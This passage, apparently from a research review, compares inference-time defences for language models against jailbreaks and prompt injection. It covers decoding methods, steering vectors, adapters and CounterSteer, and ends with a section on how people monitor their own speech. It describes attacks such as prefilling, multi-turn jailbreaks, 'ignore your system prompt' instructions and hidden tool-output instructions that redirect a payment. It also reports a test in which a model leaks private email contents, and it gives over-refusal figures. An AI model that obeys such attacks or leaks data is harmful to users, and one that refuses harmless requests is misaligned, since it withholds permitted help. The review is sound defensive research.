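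The attack figures come from searching responses for set phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a risky way to grade a method that forces those phrases. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model refused at first and then complied. They also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. Vicuna's average scores under attack fell from a range of 3.6 to 4.9 to a range of 1.1 to 1.4, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

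SafeDecoding does badly on harmless questions that sound dangerous, which MT-Bench doesn't test. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) found that it raised Llama 2's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 17.8% to 80.3%. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) measured a rise from 26.8% to 65.6% by searching for refusal phrases, but only from 20.0% to 28.4% when a language model judged the answers. Many replies probably opened with an apology and then answered the question, which is less serious than a refusal but would still annoy people.

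### Adding a steering vector

Banerjee and colleagues' SafeInfer method changes the activations first and then the probabilities. To build its steering vector, it averages the outputs of selected attention heads over about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers. It then adds the averages together and inserts the sum at layer 9.

For the second step, Banerjee and colleagues trained a copy of the model to answer harmful questions. For each possible next token, the software takes the larger of the steered and harmful models' probabilities, rescales the results to add up to 1, and subtracts 99% of them from the steered model's probabilities. For example, if the steered model's probabilities are (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and the harmful model's are (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), the larger values are (0.90, 0.24, 0.09), or (0.73, 0.20, 0.07) after rescaling. Subtracting leaves about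 (−0.05, 0.05, 0.02), so "Sorry" now scores highest because the harmful model's high probability for "Sure" lowered that token's score.

Banerjee and colleagues tested each step by itself as well as the combination. These are the shares of plain harmful questions, without a jailbreak, that got a harmful answer:

| Model and question set | Neither step | Vector only | Subtraction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
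| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 23.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |
| Mistral 7B, AdvBench | 65.0% | 54.2% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, TechHazardQA | 72.4% | 70.4% | 50.6% | 48.3% |

The subtraction accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the vector adds a few points at most. Mistral started out less safe and remained so. Only one vector design was tested, so these results are weak evidence against steering in general, but they suggest that a developer with a good logit method should check whether a second mechanism helps enough to justify the extra work.

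Banerjee and colleagues report that attack success on Llama 2 fell from 29–52% to 0–7% across five kinds of jailbreak applied to AdvBench. General-knowledge accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.5%, and over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 17.8% to 20.1%. They also report near-zero attack success on HarmEval, their own question set, but the steering examples and the harmful model's training data both came from that set, so the results on other people's questions are more informative.

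### When the attacker writes the opening

SafeDecoding protects the first words of an answer. On an open model, an attacker can supply those words through a prefilling attack, for instance by starting the reply with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The attack exploits shallow alignment, meaning that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, so the model is unlikely to stop later.

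Wang and colleagues wanted to make a large model recover from harmful openings without retraining it. They trained TinyLlama to do this instead, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that takes little compute to retrain. But mixing TinyLlama's probabilities into those of a 13-billion-parameter model at a fixed strength either made the large model much worse at maths or left it unprotected.

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) borrows from speculative sampling, a common way to speed up a large model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one. In SSD, the check uses a mixture of both models' probabilities. SSD records the match ratio, the share of drafted tokens that pass, for every block of seven tokens. On harmless questions, the two models usually predict similar tokens, so the ratio is high. On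 a jailbreak, the ratio drops because the large model tends to comply while the small one tends to refuse.

While the ratio is high, SSD chooses among tokens that both models rank highly. If these include none of the large model's most likely tokens, it uses the large model's list instead. When the ratio drops, SSD accepts top tokens from either model and gives the small model more weight. A refusal can then appear even if the large model gives it a very low probability. The table shows attack success after a harmful opening of 20 tokens.

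| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | Large model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% | 26.7% |

SafeDecoding has almost no effect here. SSD also raised over-refusal on XSTest only slightly, from 20.0% to 20.8% on Llama 2 7B, as judged by a language model. It reduced the time per token to between 71% and 92% of the usual time, though a company that already uses speculative sampling wouldn't see that gain.

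SSD made Llama 2 13B worse at maths, lowering its score on school problems from 32.3% to 26.5%. A low match ratio can mean that the small model is refusing, but it could also mean that the question is too hard for it. SSD then gives the small model more control, even though it is worse at maths. On Vicuna, SSD was also slightly worse than SafeDecoding against ordinary jailbreaks, perhaps because TinyLlama has a different conversational style.

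### Extra models and access to the logits

All of these methods except the word table need at least one more trained model or adapter, which someone has to store, run and replace when the main model changes. The models usually have to share a vocabulary too, because their logits can't be meaningfully added if the entries stand for different tokens. A developer who trains an anti-expert to answer harmful questions also has to keep it from leaking.

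Outsiders can use these methods on a closed model only to the extent that its provider discloses the logits. A list of the 100 most likely tokens was enough for DExperts. It would not be enough if a jailbreak had pushed every refusal word off the list, because outsiders cannot raise a score they do not have.

### Judging an unfinished answer

All the methods so far choose one token at a time, and a single token may reveal little about where a passage is heading. Ideally, the software would weigh each token by the chance that an answer continuing from it ends up safe:

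$$P^*(v) \propto P(v) \times P(\text{safe ending} \mid \text{text so far}, v)$$

If 10% of answers opening with "Sure" ended up safe, along with half of those opening with "The" and all of those opening with "Sorry", the formula would raise the probability of "Sorry" from 0.24 to about 0.7. The formula's last factor depends on every possible continuation, so in practice a method can only estimate it.

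Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured how well early logits predict whether a jailbreak succeeds. At each token, they subtracted the average score of typical refusal words from that of typical compliance words. Given one successful and one failed jailbreak, the average margin over the first five tokens identified the successful one 77% of the time. A rule that stopped answers based on the timing of this signal cut attack success across four models from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on plainly worded harmless requests.

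Nearly all of the benefit came from two of the three attack types. When the attacker had built up the context over several turns, the rule stopped no attacks on any of the four models. Presumably the conversation had made the harmful answer a natural next step, so the rule couldn't detect the attack from the opening tokens. Park and colleagues' rule also needed either the full logits or the scores of their chosen words, and a list of top candidates wasn't enough.

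Reward-guided decoding estimates the missing factor with a separate model trained to score text for safety. The score of a candidate token is

$$\text{score}(v) = \log P(v) + \lambda\, R(\text{text so far}, v)$$

where $R$ is the safety reward and $\lambda$ its weight. With rewards of −1 for "Sure", 1 for "Sorry" and 0 for "The", and a weight of 1, the two openings swap places and "Sorry" gets the probability of 0.67. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Immune*, use this approach for models that read images. They report that it reduced the success of text jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6 by 57.8% compared with the undefended model, and by 16.8% compared with the best earlier defence. A score for visual reasoning hardly changed, at 33.8 against 34.1, but answers took between 1.1 and 2.4 times as long, depending on the model. The attacks came from fixed collections, so nobody had designed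 them to fool the reward model.

A reward model can still misjudge an unfinished sentence. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2025) has the model write several versions of a whole sentence and keeps the best. Ding, Li and Zhang report that this lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 87.5% in attacks that combine text and images. Longer candidates are easier to judge, but the model has to write extra text that is then discarded.

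In SafeCoDe, a method by Zheyuan Liu and colleagues, another model classifies the situation as safe or unsafe from the picture and question together before the answer begins. For the first five tokens, the software then raises the logits of refusal words if the verdict is "unsafe" and lowers them if it is "safe". This helps with questions like "How do I run faster?", which is harmless if the picture shows a park but could be dangerous if it shows a cliff edge. However, a wrong verdict biases the whole answer towards refusing a safe request or complying with an unsafe one.

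In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the later ones and some limit must hold throughout. An extra variable tracks where the answer stands relative to a safety limit as it is generated, so a token that looks harmless alone can still take the answer over the limit. They prove that solving this problem gives safe answers with a probability approaching 1. However, the proof takes the measure of safety as given, so an answer that the measure wrongly rates as harmless would still count as safe.

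### Going back

CARE, a system from Hu and colleagues, holds back 40 tokens and rewrites them if a guard model flags them. The guard checks text that has already been generated instead of predicting what will come next. It runs after every 20 new tokens, so it usually sees whole phrases.

Deleting a harmful passage and having the model rewrite it isn't enough by itself, because the same model with the same context tends to write the same sort of thing again. When Hu and colleagues ran CARE on Qwen2.5-7B with requests from BeaverTails, 10.06% of answers were harmful with ordinary rewriting. In their best method, the model criticises its own draft, starting with the words "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism replaces the deleted text in the answer, and the model continues from there. This lowered the harmful share to 4.53%, while quality, measured as the share of comparisons won against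 GPT-4o, fell from 58.3% to 56.0%. Inserting the opening phrase without asking for criticism achieved most of this reduction, with 6.09% of answers harmful.

These were harmful requests without elaborate jailbreaks. As with a gate, if the guard missed an attack, perhaps because the attack asked for the answer in code, it would not trigger a rewrite.

The method made users wait for an average of 57 tokens, including the 40 held back at the start, plus the guard's own computing time. Holding back more text was a better use of waiting time than making more attempts. With a 20-token buffer, further attempts stopped reducing the share of harmful answers at around 4.5%. With a larger buffer and a single attempt, the share fell to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens and some further loss of quality. A larger buffer lets the guard read more of the passage before the user sees any of it,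 and it lets the software return to a point before the answer went wrong.

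## How do prompts, steering vectors and small trained adapters compare?

A safety prompt takes a few minutes to write and works on any model, so a steering vector or an adapter is worth the trouble only if it works better than a prompt. Studies that compare these methods directly reach different conclusions. The results depend heavily on whether someone is trying to defeat the method and on how much text separates the instruction from the request it is meant to stop.

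### Inserting a concept

The best-known comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), favours prompts. It tested how well each method could make two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. For the prompt, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. Most of the other methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept. Wu and colleagues tried each steering vector at 14 strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on another five.

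A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), for dealing with the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. An answer that is all about the bridge and ignores the question therefore scores zero.

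| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Trained edit to the prompt's activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting worked much better on the larger model, but the two simplest kinds of steering vector did not improve. Difference in means steered poorly even though it was among the best methods at detecting concepts. Given one text with the concept and one without, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. So a direction can be good enough for detecting when to intervene and still be a poor choice for steering the model.

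AxBench doesn't test safety, though people sometimes cite it as if it settled how these methods compare. In its tasks, the user asks an ordinary question and the developer asks for a mention of something, such as a bridge, so the model can do both. AxBench doesn't test jailbreaks, where the user tries to get around the developer's instructions. Its scoring also fits safety poorly, since a flat refusal would probably lose marks for not dealing with the instruction.

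*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later brought sparse autoencoders close to the low-rank adapter's score by using labelled examples to select and name the features. That adapter had scored well below the prompt.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at why prompts steer so well. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other, which shows what the prompt adds at each token. It added a great deal at some tokens and next to nothing at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. They then trained a vector whose strength depends on the activation:

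$$h' = h + \alpha\, \text{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\, v$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the intervention adds nothing at a token where $w \cdot h + b$ is −2 and adds three times the vector $v$ where it is 3. Training fits $w$, $b$ and $v$ to imitate the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte report that these vectors outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them, including AxBench.

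### When the user argues back

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), including some of the AxBench team, followed up with *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained steering vectors on pairs of answers, one with a concept and one without, so that the same vector could promote the concept or, with its sign reversed, suppress it. On Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, prompting still suppressed concepts better than the vectors did when the user's request merely invited them. On the 27-billion-parameter model, for example, the prompt scored 1.26 out of 2 and the vector 1.03.

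The ranking changed when the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 simple rules about the form of an answer, and a program checked whether the model followed them.

| Model | Prompt before the user's message | Prompt after it | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.95 or 0.52, depending on the layer |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
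| Gemma-3-27B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger models follow instructions better, and so are also better at obeying an instruction to disregard earlier ones. The models come from two generations, so size may not be the only cause. The choice of layer also matters, because in the 9B model the vector did slightly worse at the later of the two layers than a prompt placed first.

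In a second attack, the user's message contained a long series of examples that broke the rules. The vector did much better than a prompt at the start of the conversation, but about as well as a prompt placed after the user's message. A developer can therefore get some of the vector's benefit by moving the prompt, though a prompt in that position sometimes leaked into the answer.

The follow-up shows that a steering vector is harder to override by arguing with the model than a written instruction is, which is relevant to safety. But the rules it tested were still harmless, so it doesn't show that steering stops anyone from getting dangerous advice.

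### Adapters made from a constitution

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, September 2026) has the fullest comparison on harmful requests. It tests two system prompts, steering with the refusal direction, and small trained adapters on jailbreaks, harmless requests and ordinary tasks.

They had first trained the add-ons on both refused and successful jailbreaks, but the results carried over badly to jailbreaks not included in the training. So they switched to examples of good conduct based on Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its models to have. Claude Opus 5 invented situations that each put pressure on one of its principles, then wrote them up as conversations in which an assistant advises a user with a dilemma, or as short stories about an AI character. Filtering left 18,281 documents, about nine-tenths of them stories, totaling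 45 million tokens. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

Training on such text teaches a model the documents' length, tone and stock phrases as well as their values, and even harmless extra training tends to weaken a model's refusals. To separate these side effects from the effect of the values, Lowet and Kurzeja produced a second set of 18,289 documents in nearly the same way, based on an invented handbook about careful work. The handbook covers topics such as thoroughness and fixing mistakes, but not ethics, honesty or harm.

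They trained one add-on on each set and subtracted. For the low-rank adapter, the arithmetic is

$$\Delta W = B_C A_C - B_K A_K, \qquad W' = W + \alpha\, \Delta W$$

where $W$ is one of the model's frozen matrices, $C$ stands for the constitution and $K$ for the control handbook. Each product $BA$ is a correction the size of $W$, built from two thin matrices. In the main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, $W$ has about 10.5 million entries, but each pair of thin matrices has only 26,624. The adapter acts on eight layers, so the subtracted version has about 426,000 numbers in total, against more than 4 billion in the model. Lowet and Kurzeja also trained the variable-strength vector from *Steer Like the LLM* on the same documents, at all 32 layers, and subtracted the outputs of the two versions.

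Both adapters seem to pull the model away from its normal way of writing, which damages its safety training, and subtracting the control adapter probably cancels most of that pull. A less likely explanation is that the control adapter had simply learned to comply, so subtracting it indirectly adds refusal. The control adapters did make the model easier to jailbreak overall. But Lowet and Kurzeja found that applying them in reverse, with nothing else added, also weakened the model's defences, whereas reversing a push towards compliance should have strengthened them. The control vectors were also close to perpendicular to the refusal direction.

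### Sixty-five thousand tokens of horses

The system prompts worked well on short inputs. Against four fixed jailbreaks, a short safety prompt and a 4,896-word summary of the constitution did about as well as the refusal direction and not much worse than the adapter.

Lowet and Kurzeja suspected that this was because the prompt sat right next to the attack. To check, they inserted up to 65,536 tokens of *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the system prompt and one family of jailbreaks. The more text they inserted, the less the prompts helped, and eventually the model did worse with a prompt than without one, given the same padding. The refusal direction and the constitutional adapters, which act at every token, remained effective at every length.

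This is the most direct evidence that distance weakens a safety prompt, and it agrees with the earlier studies of attention and drift. Fading attention explains why a prompt would stop helping, but not why it would make things worse. The test is also narrow. It used only one family of jailbreaks, because padding alone changed the results of the others too much. Three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5-4B use a form of attention that takes less compute and may handle distant text differently. The test also didn't repeat the safety prompt after the book, which might have worked.

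### Persistent attackers, and the price of resisting them

The defences differed more when the attacker could adapt. PAIR's attacking model got up to 15 tries per request. Two multi-turn attacks led the conversation towards the harmful request in steps, often over 20 or more messages. The table shows how many percentage points each defence lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3.5-4B, and how many points it lowered the model's scores on two tests of ability. The figures are averages over the attacks of each type and, for the trained methods, over three training runs.

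| Defence | Fixed jailbreaks | PAIR | Multi-turn attacks | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate or score | 35% | 44% | 97% | 46% | 78% |
| Safety prompt | −22 | −18 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| Constitution prompt | −23 | −25 | −2 | −1 | −7 |
| Refusal direction | −24 | −41 | −8 | −2 | −1 |
| Subtracted vectors | −23 | −31 | −30 | −8 | −13 |
| Subtracted adapter | −31 | −41 | −30 | −21 | −14 |

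The subtracted versions worked best against multi-turn attacks by a wide margin. They lowered the attack success rate by about 30 points, compared with roughly 15 for the unsubtracted versions. This is a large improvement over a prompt but far from full protection, since the rate started at 97% and about two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded.

The ability columns show that the adapter nearly halved the model's coding score, while the refusal direction barely lowered it. Scores for general knowledge and school maths fell much less, by around 2 to 4 points on average.

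The methods also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On two sets of requests that only look dangerous, refusals rose by an average of 10 to 18 points, both for the refusal direction and for the subtracted methods. The increase varied widely between training runs. On XSTest, one of the two sets, the three adapters refused 7, 16 and 35 points more than the original model. The adapter that refused most was also the best at stopping multi-turn attacks, and the same was true of the vectors, so some of the protection probably comes from a general tendency to refuse. That tendency can't explain all of it, because the adapter with 7 points of extra refusals still cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 25 points. This was three times the refusal direction's reduction, with fewer extra refusals.

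Another test gave the model a simulated email account and a motive to leak embarrassing information. The model leaked it in 39% of runs without a defence and in about 3% with either subtracted method. The safety prompt made no difference, and the constitution prompt roughly halved the rate. Lowet and Kurzeja treat the lower rates as evidence of better values, but the control results make that less certain. The vectors trained on the careful-work handbook, which has no ethical content, cut leaking by 19 to 28 points, but they also lowered the tool-use score by 33 points. The judge counted a leak only if the model carried it out with a tool, so a model that has become worse at using tools will leak less. Worse tool use doesn't explain the result for the refusal direction, which cut leaking by 31 points while tool use stayed about the same.

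Raising the strength $\alpha$ improved defence but also increased refusals, both fairly smoothly, and at every setting the adapter defended better than the refusal direction against multi-turn attacks. A company could keep $\alpha$ low and raise it for sessions that a monitor has flagged, which would also limit the damage to coding. Lowet and Kurzeja recommend this use but did not test it with a real monitor.

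Three other model families (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B), each with one training run, showed the same tendencies, but the effects were smaller and less consistent. On Llama, subtracting the vectors produced broken text in the email test. In families with a public base model, Lowet and Kurzeja trained the adapters on that model and attached them to the chat model without further training. This worked about as well as training on the chat model directly. They didn't test attacks by someone who has the adapter and can optimise against it.

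### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Spotlighting is meant to protect an agent from hidden instructions by marking outside text as data. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) instead steers the model's activations while it reads that text.

The method starts from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the model obeys an instruction hidden in a tool's output. The difference in means between the two groups gives a candidate direction at each layer. A candidate is kept only if subtracting it makes the model obey hidden instructions less, adding it makes the model obey them more, and the model keeps working on its task in both cases. The last condition rules out defences that work by making the agent do nothing. Most candidates fail these tests, including one that cleanly separated attacks from ordinary text but left attack success unchanged at about 30% when used for steering.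 AxBench showed the same gap between detecting and steering.

At a few layers, the software then changes the activation of every token in a tool's output while the model reads it:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h - \alpha\sigma \hat d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma \hat d \rVert}$$

Here $\hat d$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is how much activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The fraction has length 1, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ restores the original length. For a token activation of (3, 4), a direction of (0, 1) and $\alpha\sigma = 4$, subtraction gives (3, 0) and rescaling gives (5, 0).

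CounterSteer depends only on where text came from, which is already available to the software, so it doesn't need to detect whether a passage is an attack. The gates in CLEAR and AlphaSteer depend on the model's activations, which an attacker can try to influence. CounterSteer has no effect on a conversation without tool output. It also doesn't protect against text that a user pastes from a malicious web page, because that text arrives in the user's message.

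Russinovich tested five open models. AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks, such as banking and email, with attacks planted in what the tools return. A compromise means the attacker achieved their goal. The single-message tests are separate collections, and the ranges cover the collections used for each model. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that the defended model completed, relative to the undefended one.

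| Model | Single-message attacks: before | After | AgentDojo compromises: before | After | Harmless tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% | 0–13.5% | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% | 0–17.3% | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% | 0–3.8% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 81% | 1.9% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |

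Llama's perfect score means little because the model completed only about a quarter of the harmless tasks to begin with. On gpt-oss-20b, every remaining compromise came from a task where the user had told the model to follow instructions in a document. The model arguably did as it was told in those cases, and Russinovich leaves them to other safeguards.

Steering seems to lose tasks on gpt-oss-20b mostly because it disturbs the activations at all, since two random directions of the same size lost more harmless tasks than the chosen one. The damage is also worse when the model has to reason about the steered text. When test questions were placed inside a tool's output, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points and compliance with formatting instructions by 15.2, while school maths was unaffected.

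### CounterSteer and its rivals

Russinovich ran other defences on the same 180 AgentDojo cases. These are some of the results for gpt-oss-20b. They come from a separate set of runs, in which CounterSteer did slightly worse than in the table above.

| Defence | Compromises | Harmless tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 27.3% | 88.7% |
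| PromptGuard-2 (filter) | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| AGRI (a probe triggers added reasoning) | 6.2% | 78.0% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 1.1% | 58.2% |

The prompts did worst. The strict filter stopped almost every attack but ruined two-fifths of the ordinary work. PromptGuard-2 is less useful than this table suggests. During attacks, it tended to delete the message containing the data the user needed, so the task failed anyway. The best defence depends on how much ordinary work a company will give up, though few would accept losing as much as PIGuard does on a capable model.

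The defences differed more against AutoDojo, an adaptive attack that rewrites each hidden instruction based on the defended agent's responses. After six rounds, it succeeded 67.3% of the time against undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% of the time with CounterSteer. The figures for Qwen3-30B were 73.0% and 18.8%. PromptGuard-2 gave almost no protection. AGRI did slightly better than CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, at 14.3%, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, as shown above. SecAlign, which retrains the model's weights, performed about as well as CounterSteer against both AutoDojo and the fixed cases.

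Other attacks succeeded less often. An attacker with the exact steering vector and an optimiser to exploit it succeeded in only 2 of 52 episodes. Human-written attacks that had succeeded in an earlier public contest were used to build another 2,052 episodes. They succeeded in 128 of these against undefended gpt-oss-20b and in none against the defended version. This second result is weaker evidence than the first because the contest's attackers had never faced CounterSteer.

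CounterSteer's clear weakness is an attack that changes only a detail of the agent's action. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent pays it, but to an account named in the hidden text. CounterSteer handled fixed versions of this attack. When the attacker could try 24 wordings of each, 13 of 18 attacks succeeded, compared with all 18 on the undefended model. The success rate per try fell from 71% to 30%. The successful wordings were mild and didn't read as commands.

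Russinovich traced the failure to timing. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of the hidden text did little better than guessing whether the model would adopt the false detail, but those trained on activations from the moment the model writes that detail could tell quite well. In between, the model tends to quote the hidden sentence in its reasoning and then rely on that quotation, which is not part of any tool's output. Steering during writing as well barely helped, and 11 of the 18 attacks still got through. With SecAlign, 1 of 18 got through under the same search, though its training had included similar wordings. A company worried about payments would do better to add a check on where each account number came from.

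Only gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, the two main test models, went through the deeper adaptive tests.

### Steering beside SmoothLLM

Chu and colleagues compared steering with SmoothLLM, which answers several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. They gave three models 100 harmful prompts with GCG suffixes and had Llama Guard judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers judged safe.

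| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 45 | 59 | 62 |
| SmoothLLM | 100 | 92 | 99 | 97 |
| Steering along the refusal direction | 82 | 70 | 96 | 83 |

Chu and colleagues were mainly promoting their own method, which averaged 98 but edits the weights permanently. Of the two methods that leave the weights alone, SmoothLLM scored much higher, but it used about six times as much computation as a normal answer. It also had an advantage because the test used the kind of attack it was designed for.

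Steering's result on Llama is indistinguishable from chance variation, since repeated runs of the undefended models differed by several points. Steering nearly solved the problem on one of the three models and did nothing on another, so a single average over the three is misleading. The comparison also doesn't report how often either method causes refusals of harmless requests, which makes the safety scores hard to judge.

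### Choosing between them

A developer who rents a closed model can only use prompts or methods like SmoothLLM. This limit may matter little when exchanges are short and users aren't trying very hard to break the safeguards. In the constitutional adapters study, the safety prompt worked nearly as well as any other method against fixed jailbreaks and cost the least.

Intervening at every token works better than prompting when the input is long, when the user tells the model to ignore the prompt, or when the attacker can send twenty messages. In these cases, the trained adapter is better than the plain refusal direction, unless the product depends on writing code. For an agent that uses tools all day, the adapter's 14-point loss in tool use is hard to accept, and a method confined to the tool's output makes more sense. Against machine-generated gibberish at the end of a prompt, SmoothLLM is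 the strongest of these options if the extra runs are acceptable.

These conclusions are based on small models. Lowet and Kurzeja tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and AxBench tested models of up to 9 billion. The largest model in any of these studies had 106 billion, and it is much less capable than the leading commercial systems and almost certainly smaller. It is hard to guess how the comparison would change with larger models. Prompts worked better on larger models in AxBench, where users didn't try to override them, but worked worse on the larger Gemma models when the user told the model to ignore them. A company with a frontier model would have to repeat both tests on it.

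## How do people, image generators and machines hold back an output before it is produced?

Other systems besides language models need to stop an output before it appears. People catch embarrassing words before saying them, image generators can steer a half-finished picture away from gore, and robots slow down before they reach a wall. Research on these systems bears on how late a check on a language model can come and still work, and on what it would take to guarantee safety.

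### Inner speech

A speaker who says "left, sorry, right" has corrected an error that the listener already heard. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, proposed that people can also correct errors silently. In his account, speakers turn what they want to say into a plan for the sounds, which he equates with inner speech. They check this plan with the same mental system they use to understand other people. If the plan contains an error or doesn't match what they meant, they stop talking immediately.

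Zarges (2011), in *Monitoring via the Perceptual Loop*, divides Levelt's account into three checks: on the intended message, on inner speech and on the words speakers hear themselves say. Checking spoken words is like filtering a chatbot's text while it is being displayed, since the audience has already received the mistake. The check on inner speech is closer to an inference-time intervention because it happens before the words are spoken.

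Levelt collected 959 self-corrections from 53 Dutch speakers who were describing patterns of coloured dots. In a quarter of them, the speaker only hesitated or repeated a word, as in "then right, uh, grey", without saying anything wrong. The speaker may have caught a problem before saying it, but Levelt warns that nobody can tell what the problem was, or whether there was one.

The timing of interruptions is better evidence that people can catch errors before saying them. According to *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020), hearing one's own error, recognising it and stopping takes an estimated 350 to 400 milliseconds. Yet many interruptions come only about 140 milliseconds after the error begins, and some speakers stop after a single sound, as in "v- horizontal". These speakers must have noticed the error before they started to say it. People also detect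 some of their errors when loud noise drowns out their voice. In one experiment, noise lowered detection only from 92% to 84% for consonants formed in the wrong part of the mouth, but from 72% to 19% for voicing errors, such as "b" instead of "p".

It is less certain that the inner check works by listening. Some people with brain damage notice other people's errors but not their own, which is hard to explain if the same system detects both. A rival theory is that the brain detects a conflict between two competing plans for the next word, without having to understand either. The listening check in Levelt's theory resembles a guard model that reads a hidden draft, and conflict detection resembles a probe on a model's activations. Which theory is right matters less to developers than to psychologists, because software can use either method.

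People also miss many of their own speech errors. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite analyses of recorded errors in which speakers corrected 70–80% of wrong sounds and 50–63% of wrong words. These figures include corrections made after the error was audible.

### Provoking a taboo slip

Motley, Camden and Baars (1982) tested whether people hold back a slip of the tongue more often when it would be embarrassing. Participants silently read several word pairs with the same initial sounds, such as "find lion" and "feel litter", then had to say a pair with the initials reversed, such as "lame finger". The earlier pairs made them more likely to say "fame linger" by mistake. With other pairs, such as "tool kits", swapping the initials produces a vulgar word.

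People made fewer slips of the tongue when the slip would have produced a taboo word. On those trials their skin also conducted electricity better, a sign of emotional arousal, even when they said the words correctly. Nooteboom and Quené (2008) take this as evidence that the taboo words were present in inner speech before the speakers edited them out.

The effect on slips is hard to measure because slips are rare. In *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020) had 32 German students read 152 neutral pairs and 152 taboo pairs. The students slipped on 0.91% of the neutral pairs (about 44 slips) and 0.43% of the taboo pairs (about 21), a statistically significant difference. In *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference in a French version with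 55 people, who made 37 slips altogether. This doesn't strongly contradict the German result, because if neutral slips are twice as common, 37 slips would split into about 25 and 12, which is close to the smallest difference detectable with so few slips.

Picture naming, in which people name a picture while ignoring a word printed across it, produces many more errors. When people had to hurry, they said the printed word on 21% of trials if it was neutral and on 9% if it was taboo. With more time they made almost no errors, but they took slightly longer to name the picture when the word was taboo. *The neurobiology of taboo language processing* describes two explanations. Either an inner check catches the taboo word and then examines the next word more strictly, or taboo words draw attention away from the picture. Attention could explain the delay and perhaps the skin response, but it doesn't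 obviously explain why people said the taboo words less often.

Evidence from brain recordings is inconclusive. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues measured scalp voltage and found a stronger negative signal at the front of the head 600 to 800 milliseconds after the word pair appeared when the possible slip was taboo. They interpret this as a sign of conflict between two speech plans. However, the difference was significant at only one of the six electrodes they analysed, and they chose the time window where the two conditions differed most, which can make a chance difference look real.

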